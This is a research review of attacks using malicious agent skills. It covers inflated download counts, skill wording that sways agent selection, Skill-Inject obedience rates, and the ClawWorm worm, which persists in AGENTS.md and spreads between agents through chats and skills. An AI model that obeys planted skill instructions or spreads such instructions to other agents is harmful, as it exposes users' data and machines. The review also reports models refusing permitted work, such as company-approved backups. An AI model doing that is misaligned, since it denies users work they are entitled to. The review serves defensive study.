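Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents from people by the timing of their posts. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at irregular ones. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 hours and 3.8 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

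Li classified accounts with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between.

A shutdown of Moltbook provided a partial test of the method. After about 44 hours offline, the site required every agent to log in again, which generally needed a person's help. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular posting rhythms, which suggests that people were watching those accounts closely, as the method predicts.

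Even so, the two percentages are only rough. The method could classify fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 accounts in the collection. A spam script on a timer would count as autonomous, although no model is making decisions. An agent that follows Moltbook's advice to post when it has something to share could post irregularly without any human prompting. Li's comparison with the content of the posts didn't help either, since promotional language was no more common in one group than in the other.

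Other evidence points to a few people controlling many accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or matching names, in 13.7% of agents. One operator ran 141 accounts with nearly identical names. Ning Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

10a Labs argues that its findings don't depend on who wrote the posts. That is right about the danger to an agent reading them, because a malicious instruction can work whether a person or another agent wrote it. Authorship matters more for how a skill spreads. If most of the accounts recommending a skill belong to the attacker, what looks like agents persuading one another is one person's advertising campaign. The number of possible victims also depends on who runs the accounts, because 100 accounts on one computer expose only one owner's files.

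### Whether an outbreak has occurred

An outbreak would be self-sustaining if each agent with the malicious skill spread it, on average, to at least one more agent without the attacker's help. A limited search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of this. The newest report in the results was from October, so the search could have missed a more recent case.

The nearest reports describe either a simulation or a different kind of spread. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) covers OpenAI's September 25 announcement that its automated attack-testing system had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. This happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (极客公园, 2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, describes a case that involved no malicious skill,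 in which OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language programming wiki and used it to share advice with one another.

Starting an outbreak on Moltbook in February was also difficult. Zenity Labs found that cryptocurrency spam pushed new posts out of view in under a minute by one estimate and in five to ten minutes by another. An agent that checks the newest posts every 30 minutes would have about a 3% to 33% chance of seeing a particular recommendation. Many agents would check less often, since Moltbook's instructions suggest reading the feed only every few hours. An attacker could compensate by posting repeatedly from many accounts, as Zenity did, but then the attacker, rather than the agents, would be spreading the recommendation.

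The lack of a confirmed outbreak is weaker evidence against spread in private channels, such as a company's group chat, where outside researchers can't count posts. Even on a public forum, they can see a recommendation but usually can't see whether the reader's computer installed anything. *wake-up* and ClawSwarm were designed to record which agent referred which, so their operators may have better evidence of agents recruiting one another than any of the published studies.

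## Experiments on whether a planted skill gets chosen

Outsiders can't easily see who has installed a skill, but a researcher can publish a harmless one that reports back whenever someone uses it. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, tried this in January 2026 on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, his skill was called "What Would Elon Do?" and was advertised as a way to make decisions like Elon Musk. Anyone who used it saw a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked.

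O'Reilly had noticed that ClawHub didn't check whether the same person was downloading a skill repeatedly. He used a script to push the skill's download count above 4,000, which took it to the top of the chart. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run it, according to an article on DEV Community that quotes his post. The Stack, which interviewed O'Reilly, reports that he then cancelled the experiment.

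So real people ran a stranger's skill whose popularity was fake. It's unclear how many of the 16 were drawn by the download count, because O'Reilly didn't publish a similar skill without the extra downloads for comparison. The joke in the name may have attracted some of them.

### The skill that Cisco analysed

Soon afterwards, Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for the networking company Cisco, reported running a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. Their scanner raised nine security findings, two of them critical. The skill had the agent silently send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, and it included a prompt injection to stop the agent from asking first. They called the skill "functionally malware" and noted, without naming O'Reilly, that someone had inflated its ranking to number one.

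The skill Cisco described was O'Reilly's. Its name, inflated ranking and behaviour all match. Prompt Risk DB republishes a case record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The record describes how O'Reilly set up a web server to log requests and wrote a prompt injection that made the agent contact the server. Cisco was right about how the skill worked, but O'Reilly had built it as a warning, and the server only counted visits.

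Other accounts describe the skill incorrectly. AI Productivity credits Cisco's researchers with creating it. Coinlive repeats a claim that it was a real trojan that stole wallet keys and caused financial losses, but that doesn't fit the payload O'Reilly described, and Coinlive identifies no victim. The skill doesn't belong in a count of real attacks.

The skill's text has changed since Cisco examined it. It now describes the skill as a security demonstration that makes no network requests, so a reader who checks it today will not find what Cisco found.

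### AIR's landing-page skill

AIR, the company that later reported TrojanPony, ran a much larger test and published the results on June 22, 2026. Its skill, *brand-landingpage*, interviewed users about their brand and then designed a web page with Google's design tool, Stitch. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that already had about 156 skills and 36,000 stars (The Hacker News, 2026). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the repository's stars. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

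Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, although the skill relied on outside content that AIR could change after the review. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed that content, and agents that used the skill then sent AIR their user's email address, the only data it collected. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

AIR had a commercial reason to publish a large number. It was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills, and it announced in a press release that it had $50 million in funding for what it calls a firewall for agents. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the figure of 26,000 but links to The Hacker News for the story, so it doesn't independently confirm the number.

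Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the test from records on GitHub. Hoppe found the submission, the review and the skill's file, which was still in the repository on September 23. These records confirm that AIR got the skill into a popular collection, but not how many agents sent an email address, whose accounts those were, or whether AIR could have taken full control of every agent, as it claimed.

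Public scan results mostly support AIR's account of the ratings. The April audit in Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated the same text safe. But ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) shows that ClawHub's scanner had marked a very similar skill "suspicious" four days earlier, because the skill needed an access key and extra software that its listing didn't declare. That skill is probably AIR's under another title, since the copy of its text in Implexa's *brand-landingpage* has the same internal name.

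### Where the figure of 26,000 agents comes from

The Hacker News reports that AIR counted agents by the emails they sent. Nobody outside the company can check those emails, but several directories publish install counts for the skill. Claude Marketplaces' *brand-landingpage* showed 20,200 installs in mid-May, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 30,624 in late July. If both sites used the same counter and it rose steadily, the count would have been between 25,000 and 26,000 on the day AIR published.

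That is very close to AIR's figure. An email arrived only if someone used the skill after AIR had changed the outside content, but the counter also includes people who installed the skill and forgot about it. Both numbers could be about 26,000 only if nearly everyone who installed the skill used it after that change. AIR may therefore have reported installs rather than emails.

Another possible explanation is that some people may have installed the skill in ways the counter missed, since Vibe Index describes the repository as a collection of plugins for Claude Code. The emails could then have come from a larger group, many of whom never used the skill. The public counters make tens of thousands of installs believable, but they don't show that 26,000 agents ran AIR's payload.

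Installs also continued after AIR revealed the test. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 39,900 installs in November, over 9,000 more than in late July. By then the repository had 42,300 stars.

### What wording does to a skill's place in search results

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested how search systems and agents respond to a skill's text, whereas O'Reilly and AIR tested people. They downloaded 100 popular ClawHub skills, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompts, and worked with copies rather than publishing altered skills on a marketplace.

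Many search systems convert the user's query and each skill's text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the system can rank skills by how close they are to the query. The team used a program to choose a short passage to bring each skill closer to a query such as "travel", then added the passage to the skill's SKILL.md. The added text was about 1% of the average file's length, and the team didn't change the skill's code.

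With an embedding model from OpenAI, the altered copy scored higher than the original in 86.14% of comparisons, and the average score rose by 16.4%. The first figure is the paper's "pairwise win rate", which compares two versions of the same skill and counts even a tiny increase as a win. It doesn't measure how often the altered skill came first in searches.

Saha and colleagues also used a measure closer to what a user would see, ranking each altered skill against the 20 skills in its category. The altered skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. A skill placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 15% of the time, so the passage made a real difference.

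The effect was much weaker when the team chose the passage using one embedding model and ranked the skills with another. Such passages still beat the original in about 80% of comparisons on OpenAI's model, but they put the skill in the top ten only 50% to 62% of the time, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. An attacker who doesn't know which model a marketplace uses, and can't test against it, may therefore gain little.

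ClawHub's search also takes downloads into account. The team approximated its ranking score for a skill *s* and a query *q* as:

*S*(*s*, *q*) = *S*_lex + *S*_vec + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

Here *S*_lex measures matching words and *S*_vec measures similarity of meaning. If the logarithm is natural, 4,000 fake downloads like O'Reilly's would add about 0.66 to a new skill's score. Improving a similarity score of 0.4 by 16.4% would add less than 0.07, which is less than two downloads would add.

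The paper's results fit this arithmetic. When the altered skill had 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, it beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. The team also compared altered skills with no downloads to the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. The altered skills won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% after an hour, when the new skills had begun to collect downloads.

### What wording does to the agent's choice

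After a search returns several skills, the agent has to choose one. In the paper's other main experiment, an agent was given a task and chose between two suitable skills, an original and a copy that did exactly the same thing. The only difference was one extra sentence in the copy's description. Depending on the version, this sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, pushed the agent to choose it, claimed that it was actively maintained, or claimed that it was trustworthy.

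The team ran 2,000 trials with each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. An agent with no preference would pick the copy 50% of the time. On average the agents picked it 77.6% of the time, or about three and a half times as often as the original. All four models favoured the copy, and Gemma and Qwen picked it in more than 80% of trials. Exaggeration and pushy wording worked best.

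If two skills otherwise look identical, active maintenance is a good reason to choose one, but the agent had only the skill author's word for it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of making a claim from that of a longer description, because every altered version made some kind of claim. A version with a neutral sentence of the same length would have helped separate the two.

Choosing between two near-identical skills is also simpler than a real search, where the agent may see many candidates that do different things. Multiplying 86% by 77.6% therefore would not give the chance that an agent finds and chooses a malicious skill. Saha and colleagues warn that results may differ with other models and other ways of selecting skills.

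Earlier research supports the basic finding. *A Finger on the Scale* (2026) cites two attacks, MPMA and ToolTweak, that got agents to choose a tool more often by changing its name or description. The paper itself studies a different problem, in which an already loaded skill changes the criteria the agent uses to compare options. The user's question and the options stay the same, but the agent may reach a different answer. An attacker with one installed skill could therefore influence choices unrelated to skills, such as which product to buy.

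### What persuades people and what persuades agents

People choosing a skill mostly see signs of what others think of it. The security company Silverfort observes in *Hijacking trust* that the download count is the first thing a user notices in ClawHub's search results. It also found a flaw in how ClawHub handled downloads that let an attacker push a skill to first place. O'Reilly told The Stack that people treat popularity as a sign of safety and that ClawHub encouraged them to sort by it.

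The star count beside a skill may have little to do with that skill. AIR's skill was in a repository with more than 150 other skills, and people had given the repository most of its stars before AIR's skill was added. On skills.sh, the same text also appears under a small account with two stars, where it had 64 installs. It isn't clear who published that copy. AIR's advertisement and the larger repository's existing audience could explain much of the gap between 64 and 39,900 installs.

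Badges, too, can have little to do with what a skill does. Tessl, another directory, displayed AIR's skill as "Passed", with 19 out of 20 in one set of quality scores. ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?* labels O'Reilly's skill "Official Verified" directly above text explaining that the skill demonstrates an attack. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do* gives the later version a low alert level based on statements in SKILL.md that a malicious author could also write, such as the claim that the skill collects no data.

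| Signal | Evidence about people | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 16 people ran O'Reilly's skill after he inflated its count | Downloads raise a skill's rank, which affects what an agent finds |
| Stars | AIR's skill spread widely while displaying a repository's stars | Not tested |
| Badges | No direct test | Not tested |
| Search rank | O'Reilly's skill reached first place, but he ran no comparison | Wording can raise a skill's rank, though downloads often outweigh it |
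| Description | Not tested separately | Agents chose the altered skill in 77.6% of trials |

The evidence about agents is more precise because Saha and colleagues changed one thing at a time, whereas O'Reilly and AIR changed several at once and had no comparison group. But O'Reilly and AIR tested real users on real marketplaces, where criminals such as the Paperclip attacker exploit the same signals.

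The two kinds of persuasion also affect each other. Fake downloads meant to persuade people also raise a skill's rank in the results an agent reads. O'Reilly points out that an agent following a malicious skill may in turn explain to its user why a dangerous step is necessary. By then the user may have approved so many permission requests that they no longer read them.

### How many installed skills people actually use

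SecureClaw's copy of the listing for O'Reilly's skill shows 4,501 downloads and three installs, although O'Reilly's log indicates that 16 people ran it. If the log is right, the install counter must have missed some of them. Most of the downloads were fake, so dividing 16 by 4,501 would not give the share of downloaders who used the skill.

Neither live test measured that share. Installing an ordinary skill only copies its folder, so O'Reilly's server recorded people who used the skill but not those who only installed it. AIR's emails would also miss people who never used the skill. The marketplace counters record installs but not use. Saha and colleagues had no users in their tests, only agents that had to pick a skill for a task.

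The experiments used harmless payloads, so more agents probably ran them than would have carried out a theft. An agent that contacts a web address or sends its user's email address might still refuse to upload a folder of passwords. Some models recognise such a request and stop, as one did when Trend Micro tested ClawHavoc's instructions.

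## Laboratory tests of infection and onward spread

An agent that has loaded a malicious skill may still refuse to carry out the harmful part. To measure how often agents obey, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (*Skill-Inject*, 2026) hid harmful instructions in 23 ordinary skills, such as those for editing documents or handling payments, and gave agents everyday tasks that called for those skills.

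### How often agents obey a malicious skill

The test consists of 202 pairs, each combining a harmful instruction with a task. In 76 pairs, the instruction is one no user could want, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the password to a stranger. In the other 126, whether the instruction is harmful depends on the context. For example, copying every finished document to a backup server is sensible if the user's company owns the server, but it is theft if an attacker owns it. Real attackers have used this ambiguity, as in the presentation skill Liu and colleagues found, which had a false "backup" step.

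Each agent ran in an isolated container. A separate language model then judged whether the attack had worked, using the agent's answer, the files it left and a record of its commands.

For the ambiguous instructions, the team also added a company policy to the agent's standing instructions. One version permitted the action and another prohibited it. An agent that obeyed the skill despite a prohibition had clearly failed. The share of attacks that succeeded varied greatly between models:

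| Model | Plainly harmful instruction | Ambiguous, no policy | Ambiguous, prohibited by policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
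| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Haiku 4.5 obeyed least often, but without a policy it completed only 65% of the users' own tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5. Some of its apparent safety may come from following skills poorly in general.

A policy prohibiting the action helped GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 a great deal but Gemini 3 Pro hardly at all. Even when the policy allowed the action, Opus 4.5 complied in only 1.4% of cases, and in the published examples it treated the policy itself as part of an attack. Refusing is the safer mistake, but it would prevent a company that wanted those backups from getting them.

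*Skill-Inject* gives two different ranges for how often models obeyed the ambiguous instructions when they had no policy. The range is 41% to 79% in its running text but 8.6% to 67.6% in its full results. The full results are the better guide because they list every model separately.

An attacker can also try more than once. When the researchers put the same plainly harmful instruction in five places in a skill, GPT-5.2 obeyed at least one version in 38.9% of cases, about twice its rate for a single attempt. The two figures come from slightly different sets of instructions, so the comparison is rough. Changing the user's task made little difference.

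Moving the harmful step into a script raised the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. In many cases, the agent ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the description in the skill's header raised average obedience across three models with no policy from 46.8% to 64.5%, which supports Li and colleagues' advice to check the header with particular care.

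Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, likewise found that harmful code worked more reliably than harmful written instructions. They had a program write malicious skills and kept only those whose harmful behaviour a real agent carried out in a sandbox. In total, 94.5% of the skills with harmful code passed this test, compared with 75.8% of those with harmful instructions. The program learned from its failures, so these figures don't show how often agents would ordinarily obey such skills.

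Smaller comparisons also show large differences between models. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports attack success rates of 74% against a coding agent using Qwen and about 96% against one using Gemini. In *SkillsMetric* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of a security problem in 69.3% of 150 runs with malicious skills, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 29.6% of 236 runs. Opus leaked a decoy credential only once and Gemini only 12 times, so an agent that overlooks an attack doesn't necessarily complete it. The two models faced different sets of skills, so the exact gap between them is uncertain.

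### Results on newer models

All the models in the *Skill-Inject* table are now about a year old. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three later ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It ran 450 attacks on each model in each of three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw), 4,050 runs in total.

The attacks succeeded in 58.8% of runs with DeepSeek, 49.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% with Opus 5. Newer models are therefore not always safer. Switching agent programs changed the average success rate by only about five percentage points.

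These rates cover nine ways for hostile text to reach the agent, including skills, web pages, stored memory and messages from other agents. Skills account for 50 of the 450 attacks. The team kept an attack only if it had worked in at least two of three trial runs, which raises the success rates. The ranking may also partly reflect which model the team used for those runs.

Despite its low average, Opus 5 was seriously vulnerable to instructions that arrived over the network and aimed to delete or corrupt important files. These attacks succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten with Claude Code. Opus 5's caution also limited its usefulness in OpenClaw, where it finished only 30% of the users' legitimate tasks, compared with 73% in Claude Code.

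Most tests of whether agents obey malicious skills start with the skill already chosen. *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) tested selection and obedience together. A program ranked each malicious skill against 2,000 legitimate ones, and an attack counted as successful only if the skill ranked first and the agent then ran its harmful script. Existing attacks succeeded 87% to 97% less often under these conditions. Rewriting the malicious skills with both steps in mind more than doubled the share that ranked first.

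That loss applies when software picks a skill from a large pool. A malicious weather skill has no competitors if it is the only weather skill the user has installed.

### The three conditions for a ClawWorm infection

An agent that obeys once can harm its own user. To spread an attack, it also has to keep the instructions and pass them on. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawWorm*, built an experimental worm for OpenClaw to find out whether agents would do all of this. The newest version of their paper renames the worm AgentWorm. They count an agent as infected only if it meets three conditions:

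1. **The attack persists.** The agent writes the attacker's instructions into AGENTS.md, one of the startup files.
2. **The attack runs again.** When a new session starts, the agent reads the file and carries out the harmful task.
3. **The agent passes the attack on.** When it meets another agent in a group chat, it sends that agent what it needs to become infected too.

The worm changes two parts of AGENTS.md. An entry among the startup steps makes the harmful task run in every new session. A second entry, among the rules for group chats, is an instruction to respond when someone joins. Without this second entry, an agent in a long session might not spread the worm until its next restart.

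Zhang and colleagues compared three routes from one agent to the next. The infected agent either posts a link to a page with the instructions (the web route), recommends a skill whose setup steps tell the new agent to edit AGENTS.md (the skill route), or copies the instructions into the chat (the message route). The skill route most closely resembles the cycle in which agents recommend and install skills, which nobody has yet documented in full on a live network.

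The researchers combined each route with three harmful tasks. One collected information about the computer, another wasted both computing power and paid model use, and the third fetched further instructions from a web page the attacker controlled.

### What counted as a successful trial

The test network consisted of several copies of OpenClaw on one physical machine, cut off from real users. Each copy had its own files and settings and could reach the others only through a relay that imitated a group chat. The researchers left OpenClaw's code and default settings unchanged.

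According to the first version of the paper, the researchers infected the first agent, set up the attacker's web pages, installed the skill packages in advance and announced each newcomer to the chat. The agents decided everything else. An infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade its target, each with up to four turns of conversation, and the researchers reset the whole network between trials.

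To test for persistence, the team searched the target's AGENTS.md for the worm's instructions. They then restarted the agent and looked for a file that only the harmful task would create. Finally, they announced another newcomer and checked whether the infected agent's reply passed the worm on.

A trial counts toward the main success rate if one agent becomes infected and then tries to infect another, even if that attempt fails. The team used chains of agents to test separately whether such attempts work.

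### Infection rates by model and route

The headline result changed as the researchers added models:

| Version | Models | Trials | Success overall | Success by the skill route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 180 | 85% | 95% |
| Second | 4 | 1,800 | 64.5% | 81% |
| Latest | 5 | 2,250 | 63% | 82% |

The success rate fell from 85% to 64.5% because the larger test added three models that were harder to infect than MiniMax-M2.5, the only model in the first version. Attacks on MiniMax still succeeded 84% of the time, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenClaw had become safer. If the latest version keeps the earlier 1,800 trials, its total implies a rate of about 57% for the fifth model.

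On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues break down the second version's results by model:

| Model | Attack persisted | Harmful task ran after restart | Agent passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

An agent was most likely to stop the worm at the first step, by declining to edit AGENTS.md. Once its instructions were in the file, GLM-5 passed them on nearly every time and Kimi-K2.5 about 85% of the time.

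Kimi passed the worm on more often than it ran the harmful task, so in at least 7% of its trials it spread the infection without running the task. The researchers call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". A user who watched only for stolen data or strange commands might not notice that an agent was infecting others.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they kept trying. DeepSeek complied on the first attempt in 54% of trials, and further attempts raised the total to 78%. A model that refuses once may comply a few messages later, partly because its answers vary by chance.

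Averaged over the same four models, the skill route succeeded in 81% of trials, the message route in 59% and the web route in 54%. Agents seem to check a skill's setup steps less than a request from another member of the chat. But the researchers had already installed the skill packages, so 81% is the rate after installation. If only half of the agents that read a recommendation installed the skill, the rate for the whole route would be about 40%.

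No agent removed the malicious instructions from its own startup file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the latest version, reports that the instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence. In the first version's smaller test, the agent carried out the harmful task after 12 of 15 restarts. The instructions therefore stay in place even though the agent sometimes ignores them.

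### Why copies written by a model degrade

The first version of the paper also reports a test of how far the worm could spread by the message route. The researchers ran five chains of up to five hops, each hop being the infection of a new agent. Three chains reached five hops, one stopped after three and one after two. Of the 22 attempts to infect the next agent, 20 (91%) succeeded.

Models tend to summarise and rephrase, so the instructions changed as agents passed them along the chain. In the first two hops, they read like an order from a coordinator and gave exact steps for editing the file. Later copies read more like a suggestion from a colleague, and their steps were vague or missing. All 10 attempts in the first two hops succeeded, compared with 10 of the 12 after that.

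With so few attempts, the difference between 100% and 83% could be due to chance, but the later results differ in the same direction. In the latest version, the message route averaged three hops, while the web and skill routes averaged more than four.

Those two routes hold up better because the agent only has to pass on a link or the name of a skill, not reproduce the instructions. The next agent can still get the same page or package even if the recommendation is badly worded. But the attacker has to keep the page or package online, so removing it would break that route.

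No chain could run past five hops, so the experiment doesn't show whether a worm would die out after ten hops or continue for hundreds. How far a worm spreads also depends on how many other agents each infected agent meets.

### Hermes Agent

The researchers also adapted the worm for Hermes Agent, a Nous Research program that supports the same kind of skills. The attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials using MiniMax-M2.5 and the skill route, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model and route.

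Two features of Hermes made the attack harder. Its scanner blocked the original skills every time, although it did not flag rewritten versions. Hermes also loads a skill's full text only when a conversation needs it, so the harmful task did not run automatically at startup. The lower rate shows that an agent's design can slow the worm, but the remaining 57% suggests that the problem isn't specific to OpenClaw.

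### Morris II and other experimental worms

The best-known earlier demonstration is Morris II, which Stav Cohen and colleagues presented in 2024. It spread between email assistants that automatically store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when writing new mail. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains that when an assistant retrieved a hostile email, the email led the model to copy the hostile text into the outgoing message, which the recipient's assistant then stored.

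Morris II showed that text could replicate through language models without anyone clicking anything. But its instructions were stored with old messages and worked only when the assistant happened to retrieve them. ClawWorm puts its instructions in a startup file, which the agent always reads. It also targets an agent that can run commands on the computer, and it can spread through skills and group chats.

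Zhang and colleagues call the setting of Morris II a "toy" sandbox because it used simplified email assistants. Their own test used more realistic agent software, since they attacked the real OpenClaw program, but their group chat was also a simulation, with no people or ordinary conversation in it.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026) describes a worm that moves between several different agent programs through files that the agents keep and reread. The attack differs from earlier ones, but it independently supports the idea that such files can carry a worm. The researchers also found that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one in these systems, because the model may follow instructions in the file.

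*Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that agents pass on in conversation. Agents talk in pairs, and the researchers count the second agent as infected only if its own files come to reflect the idea and contain instructions that would lead it to spread the idea. They measure the infection rate separately at each hop because an idea that persuades the first listener may be much weaker by the third, a difficulty that ClawWorm's message route shares.

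A worm can also use a language model without an agent on the victim's machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a model running on a single graphics processor looked for flaws in other computers on an isolated network, broke in and installed copies of itself. Individual attempts often failed, but the copies kept trying until one succeeded. This worm exploits software flaws, whereas ClawWorm relies on agents following instructions.

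### How far the results carry over to real use

ClawWorm's results apply to OpenClaw's default settings, including its lack of a sandbox. To see how common those settings are, Zhang and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw settings files published on GitHub by April 2026. None of the 82 files their program could read turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted which commands the agent could run. The sample is weak evidence about ordinary users, since nearly half were templates and only 14 came from active installations. It also predates the access levels OpenClaw added in August.

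The four models in the main comparison all come from Chinese companies, so it also leaves out the Claude and GPT models that many OpenClaw users rely on. Models differed widely in the tests of obedience, which makes it risky to apply the 63% average to Claude or GPT models. Opus 5, for example, might resist the worm far better than MiniMax-M2.5 did, but the published trials don't include it.

More recent models also differ in how easily another model can manipulate them. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), GPT-5.4's social engineering attacks on personal agents succeeded in 11.7% of cases when the agent ran on Claude Opus 5, 14.3% on Kimi K3 and 34.8% on GLM 5.3 Flash. These figures aren't directly comparable with ClawWorm's because the attacks did not involve skills or self-copying instructions, but they suggest that results from early 2026 may overstate how easily some current agents can be manipulated.

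The simulated chat was unusually favourable to the attacker. A real group chat carries many other messages, and an agent may pay little attention to any one of them. In the experiment, an infected agent had up to 12 turns to persuade its target, and no human was there to object. On the message route, it asked the target to paste its edited settings into the chat for checking, which a person reading along would probably have found odd. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and to fail more often at each hop.

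Other limits could make the measured rates too low. The researchers used fixed wording and did not test which parts of it mattered, whereas a criminal could keep adjusting the text for a particular model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also points out that ClawWorm and Morris II used only a few prepared harmful tasks, so neither experiment shows how well a worm would carry other tasks.

As of December 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the ClawWorm experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* restates the experiment's figures but reports no new trials. Zhang and colleagues reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw through the project's GitHub security page before submitting their paper, and say they also informed the companies behind the models. They withheld key parts of the worm. Their paper doesn't mention a reply from OpenClaw, and it is unclear whether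 the report influenced the project's later permission changes.

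## Which defences have been tested and what they stop

Agents refuse some malicious instructions, but experiments with planted skills show that these refusals are unreliable. Marketplaces, agent makers and users can add other defences before a skill is listed, when someone installs it, while it runs, and after someone discovers it is malicious. Several research teams have tested the scanners that marketplaces use at the first stage. Security companies recommend many measures for the later stages, often without reporting any tests.

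### Checking who publishes a skill

Many attackers imitated a known brand or skill, so a marketplace can check whether a publisher has a right to the name. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* on publisher names that imitated official ones. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lets a company ask ClawHub's staff to reserve, transfer or hide a disputed name. It also lets any signed-in user report an impostor, but both routes depend on someone noticing the imitation.

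An identity check could have exposed the false Paperclip account. It doesn't stop an attacker who publishes under a new name or one who has taken over a real developer's account, as the TrojanPony attacker did. Strict checks also make it harder for honest newcomers to publish.

### What ClawHub added after February 2026

After the first attacks, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal and automatically banning publishers of known malware. But antivirus engines look for harmful files, and a skill can do harm with ordinary commands. OpenClaw therefore had OpenAI's Codex agent read each skill for such risks, a check that became ClawScan. According to Unit 42, ClawHub announced on June 1 that NVIDIA would also help with screening.

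Three programs now check every new version of a skill on ClawHub. One searches the text and code for dangerous patterns. VirusTotal compares the files with the records of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to detect hidden instructions, excessive access and gaps between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. ClawScan, which mostly runs on GPT-5.5, then uses the three results and the skill's origin and moderation history to classify it as clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also publishes a "Skill Card" for each skill, which lists its publisher, its origin and ClawScan's findings.

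ClawHub blocks skill versions it judges malicious. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and don't block a skill by themselves. As of July, the labels in OpenClaw's *Security Audits* run from "Pass" through "Review" and "Warn" to "Malicious". Only "Malicious" comes with an explicit instruction not to install. A separate risk level describes how much power a skill has. A skill that publishes posts for its user may carry "Review" and a medium risk level even if it works exactly as described.

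*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports ClawScan's results for 67,453 skills as they stood on May 31. ClawScan classified 61.9% as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) as malicious. These figures can't show how accurate ClawScan is, because they are its own verdicts.

The large middle group is a problem for users. It includes a skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer that controls Roku televisions. ClawScan marked it suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram and did not properly disclose this. The warning was reasonable, but users who see warnings on more than a third of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

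The three programs rarely flag the same skills. 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one program. Koc and colleagues argue that each program detects a different kind of risk, citing the fact that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills while SkillSpector flagged 14. But SkillSpector had results for only those 14, so the comparison gives almost no evidence about what SkillSpector misses.

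Malicious skills have passed the scanners in use at several marketplaces, including the five on ClawHub that Unit 42 reported.

### Detection rates on MalSkillBench

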